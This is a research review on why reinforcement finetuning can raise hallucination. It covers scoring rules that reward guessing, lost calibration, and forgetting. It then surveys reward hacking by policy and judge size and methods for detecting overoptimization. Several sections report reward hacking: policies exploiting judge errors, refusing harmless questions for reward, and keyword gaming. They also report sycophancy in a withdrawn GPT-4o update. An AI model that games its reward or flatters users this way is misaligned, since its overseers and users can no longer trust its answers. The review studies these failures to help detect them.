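Something similar happened with OpenAI's models in 2025. That April, OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini and published a system card, a report on the models' safety tests. The card includes results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. In the table, "neither" is 100 minus the correct and hallucinated percentages.

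| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On both tests, o3 was more accurate than o1 but also hallucinated more, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown an improvement. OpenAI attributes both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

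The figures fit this explanation if both rates are shares of all questions, although the card doesn't define them clearly. From o1 to o3, correct answers on PersonQA rose by 12 percentage points and hallucinations by 17, while the share that was neither, presumably mostly abstentions, fell by 29. About 41% of the net additional answers were therefore correct. Of the questions each model attempted, o1 answered about 75% correctly and o3 about 64%.

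One would expect this behavior from models rewarded for correct answers and not penalized for false ones. But the card describes the training only as "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". It doesn't specify the reward, and it says that the cause of the results needs more research. OpenAI also trained o1, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, so the increase from o1 to o3 doesn't measure the effect of adding reinforcement learning to a model that had none.

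GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025 without extended reasoning, is a more useful comparison. A list of developers' published figures by Anand, on the website of the software vendor AIMon, gives its hallucination rate as 19% on PersonQA and 37.1% on SimpleQA. The rate for o3 is higher on both tests, while the rate for o1 is slightly lower on PersonQA and higher on SimpleQA. These models differ in size and training data as well as in reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause. OpenAI also warns that scores for models already in use, such as o1, can vary between versions.

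Outsiders can't easily check the PersonQA results. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the test is internal to OpenAI and that, as far as he could tell, the company had shared no further details about it. He also doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% deserved the dozens of headlines it received.

### Do reasoning models still hallucinate more?

The o3 and o4-mini figures are out of date, since OpenAI no longer has those models in production. OpenAI's charts for GPT-5, released in August 2025, already look very different. They cover three tests of factual accuracy: LongFact-Concepts, LongFact-Objects and FActScore. Without web access, seven models, most of them reasoning models, had average hallucination rates from 0.8% to 37.7%. With web access, the five reasoning models tested had rates from 0.6% to 5.7%.

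Neither range can be compared directly with the PersonQA rates, because the questions are different. But hallucination rates vary so much with the model, the test and whether the model can look things up that a single rate for "reasoning models" is meaningless. Web search can also reduce false answers without changing how readily the model guesses when the search finds nothing.

Some papers from 2026 treat the increase as established. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) states that rewards based only on outcomes encourage overconfidence and unsound reasoning, which increase hallucination. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also states that reasoning models hallucinate more, but cites an earlier paper for the claim. However, a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the evidence as growing and says that researchers still disagree about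 models that had both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

That disagreement concerns the models people are most likely to use, because leading developers generally combine the two methods. For those models, the published comparisons from 2025 support the claim that reasoning models have often been worse at abstaining, but not the broader claim that reasoning increases false statements. Results from o1, o3 or DeepSeek-R1 can't establish whether this remains true of the reasoning models in use in late 2026.

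The comparison is also becoming harder to make. Qwen3-32B has a reasoning and a non-reasoning mode, which come from the same training. If that training made the model more likely to guess, it could affect both modes, and switching the reasoning off would not reveal the change.

Researchers can't attribute a released model's hallucinations to its reward without information that developers rarely publish together. They need to know which responses were rewarded and whether the training data included questions where abstaining was the right response. They also need separate rates of correct answers, false answers and abstentions from before and after the reinforcement stage. OpenAI published o3's rates of correct and hallucinated answers, but not the reward or the earlier checkpoints.

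DeepSeek described its rewards in detail. R1-Zero would be a better test of the reward's effect on hallucination than R1 because it had only rule-based rewards, but neither Li and Ng nor Yao and colleagues include it in their comparisons. Tülu 3 comes closest to allowing such a test, because its developers released the checkpoints from before and after the reinforcement stage. Kirichenko and colleagues used them to trace the fall in abstention to that stage.

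## Why would rewarding correct answers make a model guess?

Suppose a rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and a policy has a 5% chance of correctly guessing the year in which a treaty took effect. A guess earns 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing earns more than abstaining whenever the chance of being correct is above zero, so a policy that maximizes average reward never abstains.

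More generally, let $a$ be the reward for a correct answer, $b$ the reward for a wrong one and $c$ the reward for abstaining. A policy with probability $p$ of being right earns $pa + (1-p)b$ on average if it answers. Answering therefore pays better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{c-b}{a-b}.$$

The right-hand side is the *abstention threshold*. It is zero whenever abstaining and answering wrongly receive the same reward, so a penalty for wrong answers doesn't discourage guessing if abstaining carries the same penalty.

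### Changing only the reward for abstaining

Kang and colleagues tested this prediction with fixed-rule rewards. They used PPO to finetune Llama 2 7B on MMLU, with a fifth option for abstaining, and on TriviaQA, where the model could reply "I don't know". Both reward rules gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One rule also gave −3 for abstaining, while the other gave 0.

A blind guess among four options has an expected reward of $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$. Under the first rule, this is better than the −3 for abstaining. Under the second rule, abstaining is better than a blind guess, and answering has a higher expected reward only when the policy is more than 60% likely to be right. The first rule creates the same incentives as ordinary answer matching, because adding 3 to each of its rewards and dividing by 5 gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer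 or an abstention.

Both policies favoured the correct answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the policy trained with the first rule increasingly guessed at random, and the policy trained with the second increasingly abstained. The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B on TriviaQA.

Because the two runs differed only in the reward for abstaining, this is good evidence that a verifiable reward can teach a model to guess or not to guess. However, Kang and colleagues had already trained the starting models to abstain half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. The second rule can't reinforce abstaining in a model that never abstains. The models also gave short answers, with no reasoning before them.

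### Questions the policy never gets right

The threshold describes the best policy, but training may not reach that policy on every question. Suppose a policy answers a question with probability $q$, abstains otherwise, and is right with probability $p$ when it answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or abstaining, the policy's average reward is $qp$. On average, answering gets $p(1-q)$ more than this and abstaining gets $qp$ less. If $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, both differences are 0.05, so training gradually shifts the policy towards answering.

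If $p = 0$, both differences are zero, so the question doesn't push the policy in either direction. Unanswerable questions have $p = 0$, and Shi and colleagues' standard training set contained none of them. The fall in abstention that they measured on unanswerable questions must therefore have spread from the questions they trained on. This is plausible, since the same parameters produce the responses to both, but we can't predict from the expected-reward argument alone how far a habit of answering will spread.

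### Do tests also reward guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech apply the same arithmetic to the tests developers use to compare models. They begin with a separate argument about why pretraining leads models to produce false answers.

They treat a pretrained model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") be this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. The share of the model's own output that is false is then at least

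$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make, and $\delta$ measures its miscalibration. For a birthday, 364 dates are false and one is true, so the middle term is small. Pretraining also tends to make $\delta$ small. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore state many false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

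This bound applies to pretrained models. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these facts, which would make $\delta$ large and remove the bound. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most tests give no credit for abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fairly good response that contains a hallucination.

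In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a developer's choices. They gave four models the SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores reported with and without a penalty of 1 point per error.

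| Model | Correct, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would reject it.

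Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. For a threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-t/(1-t)$. With $t = 0.75$, an error loses 3 points, though the 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2. When the researchers stated the rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

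Stating the rule didn't stop the models from guessing too much. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models without the safeguard scored worse than a model that always abstains. They may have kept a habit of answering from training, or they may have overestimated their chances of being right, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

### Objections to the test-scoring argument

A test doesn't change a model's parameters, so its scoring matters only if developers use the results to choose data, training methods or models. Kalai and colleagues assert this influence without measuring it. The argument applies more directly to reinforcement finetuning with a verifiable reward, because the scoring rule itself produces the parameter updates.

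The argument that rewarding correct answers encourages guessing applies less directly to a learned reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends it to reward models and judges, arguing that they too penalize abstention and favour confident detail. Some do, but a reward model doesn't have to give "I don't know" the same score as a false answer. If people consistently preferred the abstention in the comparison data, the reward model could learn to score it higher.

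The argument is a better explanation of why a model gives an answer than of why the answer sounds certain. If the correct year is 1921, a rule that extracts the final year from a response gives full credit to both "1921" and "probably 1921, but I'm not sure". The rule rewards including a year, but it doesn't reward leaving out the doubt. Graders that reject hedged answers would reward both.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers and counts a harmless mistake the same as a dangerous one. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a test that states a confidence threshold is less like ordinary use.

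A model that knew more would guess less often, but it would have the same incentive to guess. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, notes that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. It adds that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng offer a different explanation in three theorems about a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The theorems do not distinguish abstaining from answering incorrectly, so they do not directly explain why a policy would choose one over the other.

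The first theorem concerns noise in the updates. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer, and let $g$ be the gradient of that answer's log-probability. In the simplest policy-gradient method, one sampled response produces the update $g$ if it is correct and zero if it isn't. The update has mean $pg$ and variance $p(1-p)\|g\|^2$. For a fixed $g$, the variance shrinks as $p$ approaches zero, because the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. Li and Ng, however, conclude that the variance is extremely high when $p$ is small.

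What grows is the variance relative to the squared mean,

$$\frac{p(1-p)\|g\|^2}{p^2\|g\|^2} = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

which rises from 1 to 99 over the same range. Li and Ng's proof includes this weaker claim, and it is correct. When success is rare, most samples teach the policy nothing and a few produce comparatively large updates. GRPO makes those updates larger still, because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small when only one response in a large group is correct. But noisy updates mainly make learning slow and unstable. They don't systematically favour false statements over abstentions.

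According to the second theorem, the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over responses, must stay above some minimum. Li and Ng argue that this randomness increases hallucination. They assume in their proof that the policy gives every unexplored response at least a small probability $\epsilon$, since otherwise it might never find the correct one. The minimum follows easily from this assumption about good exploration, but nothing in the reward makes the policy satisfy the assumption.

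Rewarding correct answers pushes the policy toward lower entropy. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the policy gives the correct one 40% and the others 20% each. If training raises the correct answer to 97% and lowers each of the others to 1%, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.97 and the entropy falls from about 1.33 nats to about 0.17. A policy that always gives the correct answer has the highest possible reward and zero entropy. Developers can add a term that keeps entropy up, but the higher entropy then comes from that term, not from the reward for correct answers. Li and Ng themselves note that maximizing immediate reward requires concentrating on answers already known to work.

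The third theorem's main point is sound. If a policy always gives the same wrong answer, every sample earns 0 and the gradient is zero, so training on that question can't correct it. Li and Ng call this a local optimum, although their proof also describes it as a local minimum on a flat plateau. A real policy gives the correct answer some tiny probability, but the effect is similar. If that probability is one in a million, the correct answer would appear in about one of every 62,500 sets of 16 samples.

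This explains why a confident error can survive training, but not why training would create new ones, since the policy has to be confidently wrong already. The theorem applies equally to a policy that always replies "I don't know", which also earns 0 every time and gets no signal to change. The second and third theorems also involve opposite conditions, too much randomness in one and too little in the other. Both conditions could occur at different stages or on different questions, but Li and Ng's theorems don't establish when either would dominate.

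### Lost calibration

Reinforcement finetuning may also make a model worse at estimating how likely it is to be right. OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that the model after reinforcement learning was less so. GPT-4's training used human feedback, so the charts are only indirect evidence about verifiable rewards.

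We have reason to expect a verifiable reward to have a similar effect. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%, and the policy can't tell which is right for a given question. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40%. A policy that samples from those probabilities is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. A policy that always answers A is right 60% of the time, so a reward for correct answers favours giving A a probability of 1.

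Accuracy rises in this example, and the share of false answers falls from 48% to 40%, but the policy's probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty. Before training, two samples would disagree 48% of the time. Afterwards they would never disagree, so a safeguard that compares two answers would stop working on these questions. The reward for correct answers therefore causes part of the loss of calibration, which can make errors harder to catch without making them more common.

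### Forgetting

Training might also make a model forget facts it once knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied this in supervised finetuning, which uses no reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on those other facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the 8,000 unknown facts. When the team trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

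The researchers compared three explanations. Training on unknown facts might teach the model to answer regardless of what it knows, the new facts might use up its capacity, or they might interfere with similar facts already stored. To separate these, the team invented facts about entities and varied the number of facts and the style of the names. Some names looked real, such as "Bergadena" for a fictional city, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42". Forgetting grew sharply as the team added facts with realistic names, but there was almost none with random identifiers, even after a million facts. This favours interference, since under the other two explanations the model should forget with either kind of name.

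But the test can't rule out that a model guesses because it has learned to answer every question. The test counts only errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, and a model with this habit could still get those right while inventing answers to unfamiliar ones.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to reinforcement finetuning. With a verifiable reward, the model trains on its own text and receives only a score, so it encounters few new facts, while a distilled model may encounter many. This kind of forgetting is therefore a better explanation for lost accuracy in distilled models than for DeepMath-Zero's 20-point loss on TriviaQA, which followed reinforcement learning alone.

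### Training only on solvable problems

If every training problem has an answer, a policy might learn that every problem has one. Shi and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because abstention recovered when they made a tenth of the problems unanswerable. But they also rewarded abstention on those problems, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of including unanswerable problems from the effect of the reward.

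In Kang and colleagues' experiment, every question had an answer, yet the policy still learned to abstain when abstaining earned more than an error. Training only on solvable problems is therefore not enough to produce guessing on unfamiliar questions. It may matter more for unanswerable questions, where the policy has to detect that information is missing. A policy could learn to abstain on unfamiliar trivia and still treat every word problem as complete. Testing this would require training with and without unanswerable problems, and with and without a higher reward for abstaining than for an error, then measuring abstention separately on unfamiliar and unanswerable questions.

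### Errors despite knowing the facts

Models sometimes hallucinate even when they know the relevant facts, so guessing to fill gaps in knowledge doesn't explain every hallucination. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description. Only one fact in each description ruled out the wrong scientist. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

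The researchers attribute such errors to associations that were frequent in pretraining. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to be there. Their mathematical model supports this explanation only weakly, because it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidate answers, which almost guarantees that the more frequent association wins.

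Hu and colleagues tested released models, so their results don't establish whether reinforcement finetuning makes these errors more or less common. The questions were also forced-choice, so the models could not abstain. But the errors limit what a better reward for abstaining could achieve, because a model that is 95% confident in the wrong scientist will still answer when the threshold for answering is 60%.

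## Are larger models affected more?

The answer depends on whether the policy or the reward model is larger. Larger reward models usually withstand more optimization before quality falls. In some experiments, larger policies exploited a faulty reward more than smaller ones did, while in others they exploited it less or about as much. Training on more comparisons improves reward models of any size. There is very little controlled evidence on how model size affects hallucination.

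### Larger reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the proxy's size a thousandfold and kept the policy and data fixed. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, so the whole benefit came from a smaller $b$, which measures how strongly the proxy's errors lower quality. With $a = 1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and lets the policy move further before the gold score starts to fall. Larger proxies also generally improved faster as the team added comparisons.

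Some of this benefit may come from larger proxies being more similar to the gold model. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the same family as the proxies, so a larger proxy may have shared more of its errors.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a test without a gold reward model. Its researchers trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to finetune the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with the same recipe. They then scored the finetuned models on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with and without an adjustment for style. The largest reward model led to the highest adjusted score. With the smallest, the score depended heavily on the adjustment, and the finetuned model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. Response length was much more stable with the largest reward model, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME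 was around 3% higher.

Larger judges helped in the story-writing study too, though less consistently. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against judges of five sizes. Among judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, the policy's peak gold rating rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. With that 231-point Elo gap, the gold judge should prefer the story from the policy trained against the larger judge about 79% of the time. But among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter one led to a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one, 1507 against 1451.

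Parameter count is also a poor guide to judge quality across model families. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had candidate judges check responses to medical questions against rubrics, then compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the majority 90.4% of the time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more parameters, agreed only 61.9%, mostly because it accepted criteria that the panel rejected.

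### Larger policies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger one to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The results were similar whether the proxy had 12 million or 3 billion parameters. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers call for a more careful study.

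Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern with a judge as the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using GRPO with the same settings. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses against rubrics. Every 25 training iterations, the team calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge since the last check, weighted by importance, all three panel models rejected. The share began near 39% for each Qwen model and rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

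The rise could occur even if the policies learned no new exploits. Once a policy meets most of the criteria it can honestly meet, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the criteria the judge newly credits. This should happen at any size, so comparing sizes is still informative. The larger policies earned higher overall scores from the panel, so they were better at the task, but they were no less prone to this kind of exploitation. Changing the judge made far more difference than changing the policy's size. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not trend upward.

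Larger policies declined sooner in one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments. They trained policies of four sizes for about 460 steps, all with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest policies, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, reached their best gold ratings near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, but its peak was the highest of the four.

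The choice of judge also mattered more for larger policies. The table shows how much higher the policy's peak gold rating was with a non-reasoning judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy size | Advantage of the non-reasoning judge (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 |
| 1.7B | 113 |
| 4B | 135 |
| 8B | 302 |

With the non-reasoning judge, larger policies simply earned higher gold ratings. One explanation is that a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner, which Raychev and colleagues suggest but did not test. Another is that the larger policies changed more per training step. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared peaks by KL divergence, whereas these peaks are compared by training step. The KL records from the story-writing runs are too heavily processed for anyone to check whether the two studies disagree. Each curve also comes from a single training run.

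Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite pattern in experiments with DPO and similar methods. Their 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and at the same values of $\beta$ it moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones did. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and under IPO it showed little or none.

A policy trained with DPO acts as its own reward model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policy size. The larger models may have done better because they had learned the preferences more accurately. The researchers also found that response length alone predicted the reward implied by a policy's probabilities much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the other two. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features, which would also help explain why small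 separate reward models favour length.

### Policy size when a rule gives the reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison for fixed rules in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, at four sizes. Each model had to either answer a question about an image or refuse it as unsafe. The simplest rule scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A better rule also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a further version checked for words describing visual evidence. A 235-billion-parameter judge model then labelled responses as reward hacking for faults such as refusing harmless questions or inventing details about the image.

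| What the rule scored | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and refusal | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| The same, plus answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| The same, plus evidence keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less often under every rule, but a better rule often helped more than a larger model. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model with answer keywords hacked less often than the 32-billion-parameter model with the simplest rule. Checking for evidence keywords made hacking more common at every size, because a model could earn the extra reward by mentioning objects without looking for them properly.

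The table overstates the benefit of size in one respect. Under the simplest rule, the share of hacked responses fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, but the average loss of quality relative to the model before reinforcement finetuning shrank only from 0.98 to 0.64 on a 10-point scale. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of responses were still worse than those from the model before finetuning.

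The effect of model size also varied with the training algorithm. In a stress test, the researchers trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, giving 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With GRPO, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53%. With RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, it stayed at 67–68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping, it fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the largest. A study using only one of these algorithms could therefore have concluded that size helps a lot or that it makes almost no difference.

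### Agents that become capable enough to exploit a reward

The best-known evidence that capability makes reward hacking worse comes from experiments on reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, give insulin to a simulated patient and play an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas for these tasks and varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

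In five of the nine cases, larger agents achieved less of the true objective as their proxy reward rose, and in four of those the decline was abrupt. In one task, agents helped cars merge onto a highway and were rewarded for raising average speed rather than for reducing average commute time. Smaller agents learned to merge with little disturbance to traffic, but agents above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people on the ramp never got to work. The change was hard to predict from measurements of the smaller agents.

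Increasing capability in other ways often had a similar effect. Longer training raised and then lowered the true reward in the Atari game, and finer control over acceleration lowered it in the traffic simulation.

In the other four cases, larger agents did not do worse. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points. So even in these experiments, greater capability was harmful only when it let the agent raise the proxy at the expense of the objective.

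This suggests a possible explanation for the conflicting results with language models. Some exploits are easier than the task. Any policy can write a longer answer or repeat a refusal, and a weak policy has a stronger incentive to do so because it gets less reward from trying to answer well. Other exploits take skill, such as finding an argument that misleads a particular judge, and a small policy may never discover them. Larger policies should then do better than smaller ones when the reward has easy exploits and worse when its exploits are difficult. No study has tested this directly by varying policy size and exploit difficulty together.

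It would also limit how far anyone can extrapolate from the 2022 curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say their models weren't capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and that their laws may break down for models that are.

### Does size change the effect on hallucination?

A larger model can usually answer more questions correctly, so it can give fewer false answers even if training has had the same effect on how often it guesses when it can't answer. Suppose a small model can answer 30 of 100 questions and a large one can answer 60. Before reinforcement finetuning, each abstains on half of the questions it can't answer and gets the rest wrong, so the small model gives 35 false answers and the large one gives 20. If training removes abstention entirely and the guesses are still all wrong, the totals become 70 and 40. The small model gains more false answers, even though the number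 doubles for both models and their abstention rates on the questions they can't answer fall equally, from half to zero.

Hallucination rates measured only after training can't show whether larger models are affected more. In Li and Ng's results, the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave truthful answers on TruthfulQA 6.9% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 18.2% at 14 billion and 19.7% at 32 billion. The larger models were more truthful, but their training didn't necessarily do less damage. DeepSeek also built the smallest model from a specialized mathematics model and the other two from general-purpose models, and none of them had reinforcement finetuning for reasoning.

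Knowing more facts doesn't necessarily help a model recognize that a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that scale did little to improve abstention on AbstentionBench. Their comparison of Tülu 3 checkpoints comes closest to a controlled test of size. Abstention fell during the reinforcement learning stage in both the smaller version and the 70-billion-parameter one, so the problem isn't confined to small models, but two sizes can't establish whether it grows or shrinks with scale.

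Size may also affect how well a model learns to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song and colleagues tried to teach models to abstain by adding unanswerable problems to the training data. This barely worked on their 1.5-billion-parameter model but did work on their models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. However, the smallest model was also the only one specialized for mathematics, so the difference may not be due to size.

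There is even less evidence on falsehoods for learned rewards. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the three panel models rated factual correctness without a rubric, and they scored the final policy 0.85 points lower on a 7-point scale than the model before training. The run's rubric gave most of its weight to including things and little to avoiding errors. The policy had 7 billion parameters, so the result can't show whether a larger policy's rating would have fallen more or less.

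### Why released models can't settle the question

OpenAI's o4-mini hallucinated more often on PersonQA than the larger o3. This difference can't be confidently attributed to size, because OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count, training data or rewards. Released models of different sizes often also differ in their training data and rewards. A small model may have learned from a larger one's responses, and a flagship model may have had more finetuning or a better judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that an earlier study by Bai and colleagues increased the sizes of the policy and the reward model together, which could hide opposite effects.

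Whether larger models are affected more may depend on what the comparison holds fixed. Under the same training recipe, a learning rate that suits a small model may be too high or too low for a large one, and the same number of steps may move the two models different distances from where they started. The comparison could instead match models by KL divergence from their starting points or by proxy reward.

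For a proper test of whether model size affects hallucination, researchers would take models of several sizes pretrained on the same data, finetune each with the same reward, repeat the runs, and compare correct answers, false answers and abstentions before and after finetuning. Until someone does this, there is no good support for the claim that reinforcement finetuning makes larger models hallucinate more than smaller ones, or for the claim that scale will solve the problem.

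## How can these failures be detected?

The proxy reward usually keeps rising whether the policy is improving or exploiting errors in the reward model, so a training team needs measurements that training doesn't optimize. These measurements vary a good deal in the resources they require, and most detect only one kind of failure.

### A reward model trained on held-out data

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a check that takes less effort than repeated human comparisons. The team split its comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It finetuned policies against one reward model, the train model, and also scored the policies with the other, the test model, which did not influence their training. At all seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the two scores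 agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score.

The train model's score can be written as $g + s + e_1$ and the test model's as $g + s + e_2$, where $g$ is true quality, $s$ is the error that both models share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors specific to each half of the data. The gap is $e_1 - e_2$. Training the policy raises $e_1$ by finding responses that the train model overrates by accident, but it doesn't directly select for high $e_2$. A widening gap is therefore good evidence that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the train model.

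However, the gap between the two reward models' scores doesn't reveal errors they share. If raters in both halves of the data preferred confident answers, both reward models learn that preference, and the policy can exploit it without widening the gap. Anthropic's researchers call their experiments inconclusive for this reason.

A small number of human comparisons can reveal error shared by the train and test reward models. Suppose the policy's average score has risen by 2 points on the train model and 1.2 on the test model. If the test model is right, people should prefer the new responses to the original ones about 77% of the time. If people prefer the new responses only 60% of the time, the true gain is about 0.4 points, and roughly 0.8 points of the test model's increase is error. In Anthropic's comparisons, human ratings improved significantly but didn't match the reward models' predictions.

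The check requires training a second reward model and setting aside half of the training data. Losing that data may have little effect. If the achievable gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues propose, then cutting 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the gain by about 3%.

A team can also split its preference data to compare types of reward model before training any policy. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) trained pairs of reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one model from each pair for best-of-n sampling. The two models in a pair agreed much better when they used only 14 fitted coefficients to combine features extracted by a language model than when they were standard reward models. But two models that rely on the same few features will both miss whatever those features leave out.

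Separating the scores by type of prompt takes almost no extra work. At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many policies answered all remotely sensitive questions with the same exaggerated responses, such as advice to seek therapy. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, their scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. An average over all prompts could have hidden this difference.

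Ordinary checks missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In Lambert's account, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overpowered the primary rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new model. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. A held-out reward model trained on more of the same ratings would probably have had the same problem.

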